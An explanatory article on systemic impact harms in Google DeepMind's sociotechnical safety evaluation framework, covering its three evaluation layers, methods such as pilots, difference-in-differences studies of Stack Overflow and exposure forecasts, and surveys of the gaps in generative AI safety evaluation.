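# Systemic impact harms in Google DeepMind's sociotechnical safety evaluation framework

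## What is the framework, and which harms belong to its systemic layer?

Safety evaluation of artificial intelligence measures how likely an AI system is to cause harm, or how much harm it has already caused. Most evaluations look at the system alone, for instance by giving a model a fixed set of prompts and counting how often its answers are false, toxic or dangerous. In October 2023, thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a broader framework for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, the economy and the natural environment. Systemic impact harms are those that become visible at the third layer, such as worsening pay for illustrators or a loss of public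 trust in video evidence.

The framework is called sociotechnical because it treats an AI system as a combination of technology, people and institutions, whose interaction determines whether harm occurs. Most of the framework follows from this claim about what causes harm. In particular, a test that leaves out the people and institutions cannot determine whether a system is safe.

### An argument from safety engineering

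The reasoning comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around American military programmes in the 1950s and 1960s. Before then, safety engineers mostly assessed each component in isolation, listed the ways it could fail, and treated the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues trace this approach to industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings, and they argue that it fails where software and people interact freely.

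Their main source is Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification over time under given conditions, and an engineer can measure it for a single valve. Leveson argues that the safety of the valve has no meaning until someone specifies the plant around it. In her other example, a gun that may be both reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert is no longer safe in a crowded mall, though its reliability is unchanged. Engineers call safety an emergent property because it belongs to the whole system, not to any single part. One of Leveson's cases is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook sensor noise for a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the descent engines.

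A capability is the AI equivalent of the valve. Weidinger and colleagues compare an application for accessing news with a tool for creative collaboration. Both might run on the same model and produce factual errors at the same rate, but the errors matter more where readers treat the output as true. A factuality test score is useful, but it isn't enough to establish whether either product is safe.

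The analogy has limits. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which somebody identifies the constraints a system must respect and enforces them. The operator of a chemical plant can do this, but nobody is in quite that position in a national labour market. Leveson does count regulation and culture among the possible controls, and suggests that the financial system could have used some of this thinking before its meltdown. The DeepMind framework mainly adopts her diagnosis. Later work still draws on older fields. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) looks for lessons in transportation, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering, including that metrics must apply to real-world performance.

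### Three targets of analysis

The layers differ in what the evaluator examines. At the capability layer, the evaluator examines the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data, filters and the energy used to answer a query. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies the people who use a system or come across its outputs, and asks whether it works for them, whether it works better for some groups than for others, and whether they come to rely on it too much. At the systemic impact layer (or systemic layer), the evaluator examines the wider world around the AI system, from a single institution to an economy. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) draw the layers as concentric rings, with an arrow marked "context" pointing outwards, in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary for general readers.

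Evaluators can work on the layers, drawn as rings, in any order or at the same time, and no layer depends on another's findings. The framework also does not rank the layers by importance. Before anyone releases a system, one team can inspect its training data while psychologists study how people come to believe a machine and economists study how a comparable technology affected an industry.

Weidinger and colleagues concede in their appendix that harms to society appear only after a system has been adopted and time has passed, so researchers can't measure them empirically until people are using the system. Before release, evaluation at the systemic layer is limited to forecasts, simulations and comparisons with other technologies. Researchers can do this work before or after evaluating the other layers.

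Influence also runs inwards, so a change in society can change a model's capabilities. The people who label data for a developer bring their own society's opinions to the job, and their labels then shape the model.

The same harm can appear at every layer, as the framework's example of dangerous biological information shows. At the capability layer, an evaluator checks whether the model will output such information. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator estimates how likely it is, in different contexts, that a user who means no harm, perhaps using the AI system as a laboratory assistant, will follow its instructions and accidentally assemble a dangerous compound. For users who want to cause harm, the evaluator measures friction, meaning how hard it is for them to put the dangerous capability to use. At the systemic layer, researchers model the routes by which a new biohazard made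 with the help of this information might spread.

These three inquiries can give different answers. A model might print a hazardous recipe that almost nobody could carry out, in which case a test of outputs alone would overstate the danger. It might also give laboratory advice that looks harmless but goes badly wrong in inexperienced hands, and the same test would miss it. The example is only an illustration, and the paper reports no results for it. As the example shows, the systemic layer is odd in that the event under study may never have happened.

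### What the systemic layer contains

Why have a separate layer for society at all, if every effect on society passes through individual users? Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons.

Some effects appear only at scale. The framework's example is "algorithmic monoculture", in which knowledge and creative work grow more alike because so many people depend on the same systems. Suppose ten thousand students ask one model for help with an essay. Each essay may be good, perhaps better than the student would have managed alone. A reader of any single essay would find nothing wrong, because the loss of variety is only visible across the whole set.

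Other effects occur in individual users but are too small for ordinary studies to detect. Suppose a system harmed one user in 10,000. A laboratory study with 500 participants would have about a 95% chance of finding no cases, but among 100 million users there would be 10,000. The paper gives the example of the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it.

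These reasons are quite different, though the paper lists them together. A large enough user study could in principle detect the rare harm. It would reveal a monoculture only if the researchers also compared participants' work with one another, which would no longer be a study of individuals.

The layer's name can be confused with "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers only risks that are specific to general-purpose models with capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced ones, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. DeepMind's "systemic impact" describes where an evaluator looks for harms, so it also applies to a modest model used in one clinic.

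The economy is the first system listed in the framework. Evaluations of it cover labour markets and productivity, and their results are hard to interpret even when the data are good. A forecaster may establish that AI could do much of the work in an occupation and still not know whether its workers will become more productive or lose their jobs, because that depends on how employers deploy the technology.

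The systemic layer also includes harms to creative work and public goods. A public good here is a stock of material that anyone may use, such as Wikipedia or the creative commons. It can decay if it fills up with synthetic or inaccurate content, and you couldn't see this happening in any single user's session with a chatbot.

The framework's systemic layer also covers political polarisation and trust in public media. Whether false content does lasting damage in these areas depends partly on factors largely unrelated to the model, such as a country's norms about sharing information and whether it has fact-checkers and other authoritative sources.

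Evaluators can also study who benefits from AI by comparing the use of AI tools across countries and asking which people or firms capture most of the value. Average gains don't show this distribution, because a technology can raise output overall while nearly all of the benefit goes to a few groups.

Weidinger and colleagues include small, local systems in the systemic layer, such as a hospital where an AI tool changes how staff provide care. Another of their examples is a school, where an evaluator might study how pupils use generative AI, under what circumstances, and who regards which uses as cheating. Trust can be local too, since people may believe a system more readily when their friends and colleagues all use it. Because a single hospital is not large scale, the layer must be defined by its target of analysis rather than by scale, even if scale explains why many of the harms stay hidden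 at the other layers.

Local detail matters most for harms to the natural environment. Under the framework, an evaluation of an AI system's infrastructure might consider the biodiversity and resilience of the local ecosystem, the nature of the energy grid, and the social and economic effects on residents. These factors interact, so a data centre that draws on nearby water for cooling may do more harm where farmers already compete for water than in a wet region.

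### Harm areas are a separate classification

Besides the layers, the paper contains a taxonomy of harm, which the authors assembled from earlier lists. It has six areas. Representation and toxicity harms include stereotypes, hateful content and worse performance for some groups. Misinformation harms concern false beliefs and damage to shared information. Information and safety harms cover leaks of private data and the release of hazardous knowledge. Malicious use means fraud, influence operations, cyber attacks and the like. Human autonomy and integrity harms include manipulation, overreliance and the use of someone's likeness without consent. The last area, socioeconomic and environmental harms, has five entries. The authors marked each of their examples as either a real case or an anticipated one:

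| Entry | What it covers | Example | Status in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair distribution of benefits from access to models | Some groups miss out because of their hardware, software, skills or location | Better hiring and promotion prospects for people with access to generative AI | Anticipated |
| Environmental damage | Harm to the environment from developing and running models | A net rise in carbon emissions from widespread use | Anticipated |
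| Inequality and precarity | Greater social and economic inequality, and insecure or low-quality work | Lower pay and precarious conditions for illustrators and sound designers | Real |
| Undermining of creative economies | Synthetic works take the place of originals and hinder human creativity | Aesthetic styles that grow more alike | Anticipated |
| Exploitative data sourcing | Exploitative labour practices in the building of AI systems | Annotators' exposure to toxic audiovisual content | Real |

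So for three of the five, the list was a forecast when it appeared.

The harm area describes what kind of damage occurs, while the layer describes where an evaluator looks for it. The two are easy to confuse because their wording overlaps, but the systemic layer is not limited to these five, and the other areas are not confined to the inner layers. For example, the taxonomy lists erosion of trust in public information under misinformation, but the proposed way to measure it is at the systemic layer, through shifts in trust across a whole population.

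Some socioeconomic and environmental harms can also be evaluated outside the systemic layer. The harm to annotators who have to look at toxic material counts as socioeconomic, but Weidinger and colleagues place its evaluation at the human interaction layer, where researchers can survey or interview the annotators. Carbon emissions count as environmental, but an early sign of them, the energy a model uses, is evaluated at the capability layer.

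Under the framework, evaluators can detect and assess the same broad areas of risk at each layer, so strictly speaking no harm belongs to the systemic layer alone. Only a harm's effects on an institution, a market, a public or an ecosystem are specific to that layer. These effects make up most of the harm when jobs are lost or a shared resource declines, whereas much of the evidence of stereotyping in images is already in the outputs.

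### Where one layer ends and another begins

A classification by target of analysis works only if people can tell the targets apart, which is fairly easy for environmental harm. Energy use per query falls under capability because it is a property of the model and its hardware, while the water a data centre takes from a local source falls under systemic impact because it is an effect on the surroundings. That effect depends on the data centre's location and the number of queries as well as on energy use per query. If engineers halve the energy per query while the number of queries triples, total energy use still rises by half. In the framework, energy use is therefore a proxy, an early indicator that evaluators should check against actual environmental effects.

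The line between human interaction and systemic impact is much harder to draw. Weidinger and colleagues call for studies of human interaction in real settings, such as hospitals and police units, but they also use a hospital and the police as examples when they describe the systemic layer. They cite a 2020 study by Marda and Narayan of an AI system in a police force for both layers, once as an example of research at the point of use and once as evidence that a system can amplify discrimination within an institution. They also split programming between the layers, placing the quality of code that a person writes with AI assistance under human interaction and the effect of such assistance on developers' productivity under systemic impact.

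The boundaries between the framework's layers are gradual, and Weidinger and Isaac describe the layers as "a matter of degree, rather than being neatly divided". One method can also serve more than one layer. Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, shows both what the model can do and how hard it is for a person to misuse it. Likewise, if a system works worse for some groups of users, this may foreshadow unequal effects on those groups in society at large.

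This answer is good enough for someone planning an evaluation. A hospital that wants to know how an AI tool affects its patients doesn't need to decide which layer the study belongs to, as long as someone looks beyond the model. The answer works less well for anyone who wants to sort existing studies by layer and count them, as the DeepMind team went on to do. A study of police officers working with an AI system has to be assigned to one layer or the other, and that choice changes the counts even though the study's findings stay the same.

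## How can a systemic impact be measured?

Nobody can observe a loss of public trust directly, so an evaluator first has to choose a measurable proxy for it. Weidinger and colleagues call this step operationalisation, and they concede that it always loses some information. For example, an evaluator might use the number of weekly posts on a forum to measure the health of shared knowledge, but that number could hold steady while the answers got worse. The evaluator then has to work out how much of any change came from AI. The framework's appendix groups the available methods into pilot studies, impact assessments, and forecasts and simulations.

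### Pilots and staged releases

In a pilot or staged release, an organisation gives an AI system to some of its people before others, and researchers compare the two groups while only one has it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) makes this comparison among 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

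The company introduced the assistant mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget covered a limited number of agents, members of the same team gained access in different months. On average, 5% of a team had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it by January 2021. During the rollout, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

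Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, which could have distorted the result. Agents who eventually got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour without it, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. The estimated productivity gain was 24% when the researchers controlled only for date and location. It fell to 15%, or 0.30 extra resolved issues an hour, when they also controlled for differences between agents and for agents' growing experience. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

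That study covered only one firm and used GPT-3, which is now several generations old. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each customer chat. Agents worked faster and customers gave them better ratings, whereas satisfaction had not changed at the American company. But the assistant had no significant effect on how often customers came back within three days with the same problem. Weaker agents again gained the most. The best agents did worse on both ratings and repeat contacts, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Two careful studies of the same occupation therefore differ on which outcomes improve, so it is risky to generalise from either.

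A deeper problem with pilots is that they miss what economists call equilibrium effects, the changes that appear only when a whole market adjusts. If a company needs 100 agents to handle its chats, a 15% productivity gain would let 87 do the same work. In a pilot, all 100 probably keep their jobs, and the visible result is better service. If every company adopts the tool, some may cut staff, while others may use the lower cost to offer support to more customers. The extra pay that experience earns might also fall, since agents with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant. Wide adoption could therefore cancel or even reverse the effects found in a small trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study can't settle this, because they had no data on wages or on the firm's overall demand for labour.

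### Impact assessments

Some impact assessments take place before deployment and use structured questions about what might go wrong. Others are done afterward to establish what happened, and they need a substitute for the control group that a trial provides.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, provides an example of how researchers can measure a systemic impact. Its archive is free to read, and AI developers use such archives to train language models. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the answer helps only that person and is not added to the archive. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated how much posting fell because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Posting was already declining, from roughly 110,000 posts a week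 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so comparing the number of posts before and after the release would not have been enough to isolate ChatGPT's effect.

They began by choosing four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two serve programmers in Russian and Chinese, and OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two cover university and research mathematics, a subject at which ChatGPT was then poor. Next they checked that all five sites had followed similar paths during the 48 weeks before the release. Finally, they measured how far Stack Overflow departed from the other four in the 25 weeks after it. Economists call this design difference-in-differences, and in simplified form the model is:

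log(weekly posts) = platform effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after the release) + error

The platform effect captures lasting differences in size between the sites, and the week effect captures anything that affects all the sites at once, such as a holiday. β is the extra change on Stack Overflow after removing both effects. The estimate was −0.163, which converts to an average fall of 15% (1 − e^−0.163) over the six months. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. The raw count fell by a third over the same six months, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated ChatGPT's effect.

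The accuracy of the estimate depends on the comparison sites. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, so their sites probably lost posts to it as well, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore treat the 25% estimate as a lower bound. They also checked whether ChatGPT had removed only the weak questions, and found no significant change in the votes that posts received.

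Other researchers got similar numbers for Stack Overflow. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* puts the average fall in questions at 14%, reaching 28% by May 2023. For questions alone, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had a smaller and less certain figure of 10%. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, published in May 2024, also reports a decline on Stack Overflow, but no evidence of any effect on Reddit communities that discuss overlapping topics. The damage to Stack Overflow is therefore much better established than any damage to shared knowledge as a whole.

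The comparison was also valid only for a short time. By 2024, programmers in Russia and China had capable models of their own, and models had become much better at mathematics, so none of the four comparison sites still worked as a control. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend the analysis, although Stack Overflow's weekly posts had dropped to 30,000 by May 2024. Researchers will keep facing this problem because places without a technology become harder to find as it spreads.

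Weidinger and colleagues criticize retrospective assessment on two general grounds. First, causes are hard to isolate without a natural experiment, such as a policy that gives some places access and not others, and even then the analysis rests on strong assumptions. Second, the evidence arrives too late to guide development. They could cite an early version of the Stack Overflow study in October 2023, but ChatGPT had been public for almost a year by then.

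Collecting reports of individual incidents takes relatively little work, but it is poorly suited to systemic harms that develop gradually. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported cases of harm. The two databases they used define an incident as a single event, so a harm that builds up over years, such as the devaluation of human creativity, is unlikely to get an entry. A low number of reports is therefore very weak evidence that a gradual harm is rare.

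### Forecasts and simulations

Researchers can forecast a systemic impact before the harm occurs. In a typical labour market forecast, they break each occupation into tasks, judge which tasks AI could speed up, and combine the results into a measure called exposure. "GPTs are GPTs" (Eloundou et al., *Science*, 2024), the best-known estimate for language models, counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Both people and a language model judged the tasks. With a simple chat interface, about 1.8% of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed. Including software that companies had built or would probably build around the models raised the share to just over 46%.

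One assumption accounts for this 25-fold difference. Weidinger and colleagues warn about this kind of sensitivity and ask forecasters to be open about their data and definitions. An exposure score also doesn't show whether a worker gains or is displaced. A support agent has the same score whether the employer supplies an AI assistant or replaces the agent with a chatbot.

Employment data could eventually show which of these happened, but attribution is again a problem. In November 2026 Axios covered a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US under the headline "1m+ missing jobs". According to the report, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because companies held back on hiring rather than laying people off. The report rightly names AI only as a possible cause, since higher interest rates or a correction after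 a burst of hiring could also leave employment below the earlier trend. Stack Overflow could be compared with four sister sites, but researchers have no equivalent American economy without AI to use as a comparison. They can compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, but those occupations also respond differently to other economic changes.

Simulations let researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Paliskara and colleagues did this for AI agents in "Worse Together" (November 2026), using four simulated settings in which users shared resources. Groups ended up worse off when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Testing any one agent alone could miss this effect.

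The result may not carry over to real groups, because people might notice the problem and agree on rules, or switch the agents off. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues considered the simulation of human participants too immature to support responsible decisions about AI development. Simulations have improved since then, but each still includes only the reactions that its designers built in or its models generate.

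### Misinformation as a worked example

The framework's appendix describes how to evaluate misinformation at all three layers. Evaluators check the accuracy and credibility of outputs at the capability layer, and whether those outputs deceive or persuade people at the human interaction layer. For the systemic layer, Weidinger and colleagues propose two main indicators: public trust in media and information, and the prevalence of synthetic content.

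Research on social media offers precedents for tracking trust across a population, including causal evidence linking digital media use to low trust in politics and the media. But trust changes for many reasons, and a fall is hard to interpret even if AI caused it. If more of the videos in circulation are fake, people are right to be warier of videos. The harm occurs when people reject genuine evidence, so a useful survey would have to measure trust in reliable and unreliable sources separately.

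The framework's suggested model for measuring prevalence is a 2020 study of fake news in the United States by Allen and colleagues, which used nationally representative samples of what people consumed on phones, computers and television. This design measures how much fake news people see, which can be very different from how much exists.

Data from the streaming service Deezer show how much the AI-generated share of uploads can differ from the share of streams. The data concern music, so they test the indicator rather than the harm. Deezer has run a detector on its uploads since January 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks draw only 1% to 3% of streams, as The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up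 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported in April, so the upload figure alone could wrongly suggest that synthetic music had taken over. The range was the same in October.

The gap between supply and exposure is real, but the two figures overstate it. One covers only new uploads, while the other covers listening across the entire catalogue, most of which predates the surge in AI-generated music. Deezer also lowers the second figure by excluding AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, more than 42 million of them according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The low share of streams therefore reflects Deezer's policy as well as listeners' tastes, and the share might be much higher on a service that recommended the same tracks.

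Synthetic music's reach looks larger when measured by people instead of streams. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) cites internal Deezer data showing that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users think they have none. Synthetic music can therefore make up half of uploads and a small share of streams, yet still reach most listeners. Which measure matters depends on the harm. The share of streams matters for a musician's income, but a single exposure to false news may be enough to cause harm.

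All of these figures depend on the detector. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's tool could recognise only songs made with certain generators, and that people could bypass it. If uploaders moved to a generator that the tool didn't know, measured prevalence would fall even if the real figure rose. Listeners cannot replace the detector. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that 97% of people in a blind test could not tell two AI songs and one human song apart. Random guessing should do better than that, so either the songs misled people or the scoring was strict.

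Weidinger and colleagues anticipated the difficulty and treated detection as a separate subject for evaluation. One approach is watermarking, which hides a signal in a system's output, such as a pattern in the choice of words or a tiny change to an image's pixels. As of 2023, cropping or resizing an image could make a watermark undetectable, and detection tools did poorly on languages other than English and on the compressed files common on social media. Deezer's experience suggests that a prevalence figure should always come with the detector's error rate and a list of the generators it covers.

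### Collingridge's dilemma

This timing problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, an evaluation can still change its direction but has little evidence to draw on, and by the time the evidence is much better, the technology is harder to change. Exposure estimates can be published before employers have decided anything, but they don't predict what employers will decide. The Stack Overflow estimates are much more certain, but they describe programmers who had already changed their habits.

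Weidinger and colleagues recommend that evaluators combine methods and work at several points in a system's life, including after release. They add that the dilemma is somewhat less severe for software, because developers can update it after deployment at some cost. Updates help with some harms more than others. A developer can withdraw a dangerous feature in a day but can't recover the answers that programmers never posted.

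The case for mixing methods is stronger, because the methods have different weaknesses. A pilot has a control group but can't capture effects across the labour market, which employment statistics cover without a control group. Researchers can use an exposure forecast to choose which occupations to watch, run a pilot in one of them to see how the tool changes the work, and check later data to see whether jobs and wages moved the way the pilot suggested. This only works if someone starts recording early, since an evaluator who starts collecting data once a harm is visible has no baseline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could reconstruct the months before ChatGPT because Stack Overflow's archive was public and went back to the site's launch.

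## How few systemic evaluations did the authors find, and has the gap closed?

Alongside the framework, the DeepMind team surveyed existing safety evaluations for generative AI. In a chart, Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. If the total was about 200, as in a follow-up survey, about eleven evaluations covered systemic impact. The team called the shortage of evaluations beyond the capability layer the "context gap".

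### The 2023 survey

Weidinger and colleagues and their reviewers listed every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. To be listed, an academic paper or online report had to contain an evaluation, meaning either a set of inputs with a metric or the application of a method such as a user study. It also had to include results from a generative AI system, so the team left out tests that someone could have run on such a system but hadn't. They then coded each entry by harm area, layer and output modality (text, image, audio, video or a combination), and published the list as an evaluation repository.

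The survey found two other gaps. The coverage gap is the lack of evaluations for some areas of harm, and it was widest for information and safety harms, human autonomy and integrity harms, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Even the areas with the most evaluations were covered narrowly. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but 60 of them covered only text, and 17% tested how two genders are associated with occupations. The multimodal gap is the lack of evaluations for anything other than text. Three quarters of all the evaluations targeted text, while four evaluations targeted audio and none targeted video.

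Two explanatory sentences in the October 2023 preprint's list of gaps appear to be swapped. The sentence under "context gap" is about evaluations clustering in text, while the one under "multimodal gap" is about evaluations clustering at the capability layer. Weidinger and Isaac's summary matches them correctly.

### A more systematic search

The earlier percentage had a weak basis because it came from a list of evaluations that the team happened to know. Most of the same team therefore repeated the exercise with a proper search, described in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining the names of harm areas and well-known models with terms such as "audit" and "social impact". They also read the documentation that developers publish with their models,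 followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. The search covered publications from January 2018 to 15 December 2023 and found more than 200 evaluations.

Systemic and human interaction evaluations were still rare. They were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for harms to human autonomy and integrity, which makes sense, since unemployment and overreliance are hard to study by reading a model's outputs. Rauh and colleagues chart the split by layer but give no percentages in the text, so 5.3% is still the best available figure for the systemic layer.

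In the first survey, information and safety harms were among the three worst-covered areas, but in the second, malicious use had replaced them. The cut-off dates were only nine weeks apart, so the change probably reflects how the team searched for and sorted evaluations more than it reflects new research. The coverage gap, which the 2024 paper calls the "risk gap", is therefore less stable in its details than the context gap, which both surveys found.

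Rauh and colleagues offer several explanations for the context gap. One is that AI practitioners are used to automated benchmarks and like them, and much of machine learning rests on the assumption that a system can be tested apart from its surroundings. Another is that many evaluations first appear when a developer announces a large model, and those announcements mostly cover capabilities.

Access also affects what evaluators study. Anyone can send prompts to a commercial model through its public interface, but outsiders usually can't inspect its training data or filters. Rauh and colleagues use this to explain why evaluators concentrate on outputs even within the capability layer. It probably contributes to the context gap as well, since a public interface doesn't show who uses a model or what they do with its answers.

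They argue that economics, ethnography and research on human-computer interaction already have suitable methods, but that systemic evaluations lack money and people from those fields. They suggest that AI companies hire more widely and that funders offer seed grants for this kind of work.

### What the shares measure

Both surveys count each evaluation once, regardless of its size or quality. A set of a few hundred prompts is one entry, and so is a study of thousands of customer support agents over several months. Rauh and colleagues say that they did no quality control and that inclusion is not an endorsement. The percentages therefore don't measure quality, even though a field with eleven excellent systemic studies would be in better shape than one with fifty poor ones.

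They also depend on how fast the total number of benchmarks grows. Suppose the number of systemic evaluations tripled from 11 to 33 while the total grew from 200 to 1,000. The systemic share would fall from 5.5% to 3.3%, even though people would know far more about systemic impacts.

With numbers this small, how coders sort borderline cases matters. If there were 200 entries in total, about 18 would be in the human interaction layer. Moving four of those to the systemic layer would raise the systemic share from 5.3% to about 7.5%.

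The inclusion rule has a larger effect. It requires results from a generative AI system, so it excludes research on earlier technologies, including some that the framework recommends. For example, the 2020 study of fake news by Allen and colleagues would not qualify. The rule is reasonable for a survey of what people have done with generative AI, but it makes usable methods look scarcer than they are.

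The search may also have missed some relevant work. Rauh and colleagues included only publications in English, and an economist who studies wages after the arrival of chatbots might not call the result a safety evaluation or use any of the search terms. The search did find some of this literature, since Rauh and colleagues mention the exposure study by Eloundou and colleagues as an evaluation that was hard to assign to a modality.

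Finally, the surveys came early. The first one ended less than eleven months after ChatGPT's release, so some of the gap existed because there was nothing to measure yet.

The context gap would remain even if the surveys had missed half of all systemic evaluations and nothing else, because the true share would still have been only about 10%. The finding that such evaluations were rare therefore deserves much more confidence than the exact figure of 5.3%.

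### Who reports on social impact?

The largest later study of the subject is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They compared first-party evaluations, which developers do on their own models, with third-party evaluations, which anyone else does. They analyzed 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They also interviewed ten people who work for commercial and non-profit developers.

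Annotators scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects. A score of 0 means no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand and interpret the result. For environmental and financial costs, they adapted the scale to cover hardware and resource use. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64.

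The study's design accounts for part of this large difference. A developer's release report scores 0 on every subject it doesn't cover. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party sources by searching for work on these subjects, so an outside group that didn't cover a subject did not get a 0 for it. The two averages therefore aren't directly comparable. The 0.77 average also seems to include evaluations that developers published after release, because the industry average at release was lower, at 0.56.

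The share of release reports with no evaluation at all is easier to interpret:

| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party results in the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
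| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders have published a great deal about offensive content, which anyone can test with prompts. The dataset includes nothing from them on the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators, because developers and their contractors hold that information.

The average score for environmental reporting in release reports fell from 2.25 out of 3 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Each quarter covers a different set of models, and the 2022 figure is based on only four, so the averages partly reflect who was releasing models at the time. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines in both environmental and bias reporting when they followed individual developers from one release to the next.

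The interviews suggest that this is a choice. One employee of a commercial developer said "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that their company played down bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, and few people outside Europe and North America agreed to take part. Still, the evidence of a choice is fairly convincing for environmental impact, because developers had already shown that they could report environmental figures.

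Missing disclosures also hinder evaluation at the systemic layer. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal the postcode of their data centres. Without a location, outside researchers can't work out the environmental harm caused by a data centre's energy use.

### Why that study can't settle the question

Reuel and colleagues took their seven subjects from *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023). This guide developed from workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. A later version, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, was published as a chapter in an Oxford handbook in December 2025.

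Solaiman and colleagues divide social impacts into two groups. The first contains the seven subjects in the table, which evaluators can examine in a base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application. The second covers effects on people and society, and has five categories:

- trustworthiness and autonomy
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority
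- labour and creativity
- ecosystem and environment

For example, measuring biased associations in a model's outputs belongs to the first group, while linking those associations to discrimination across a society belongs to the second.

Reuel and colleagues studied only the first group, because developers control these properties and can often assess them without knowing how people will use the model. But most of the systemic layer is in the second group. In DeepMind's terms, the seven subjects belong mostly to the two inner layers. The study is good evidence that developers disclose little about social impact, but it doesn't count systemic evaluations, so it can't show whether the context gap has closed.

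Reuel and colleagues say they didn't use the DeepMind taxonomy because it is "too narrowly scoped to only model behaviors". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, whose taxonomy includes the exploitation of data annotators by employers and whose third layer covers only effects outside the model. The description would fit most of the evaluations that the DeepMind team found, but the team presented their narrow scope as the problem. The criticism is also odd because the new study itself leaves out effects on society. A simpler reason to prefer the other taxonomy is that it already separates the properties of a base system from everything else. Solaiman and Talat, who worked on that taxonomy, also co-wrote the new study.

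### No newer count by layer

No review from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the DeepMind count, and the nearest equivalents sort evaluations in other ways. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance, such as toxic answers to a fixed set of prompts. Only two were designed so that they could reveal entirely unforeseen risks. The review covers only benchmarks, so it would have missed a labour market study or a survey of public trust, and it can't be used to estimate the share of evaluations that address systemic impacts.

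A typical safety score is far from a measure of harm. For 79% of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how common that request is in real use. In their example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts for hateful or toxic content. After the adjustment, the model would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful or toxic ones in every 100,000 queries. This adds some context to a capability score, but it still doesn't measure what happens to anyone afterwards.

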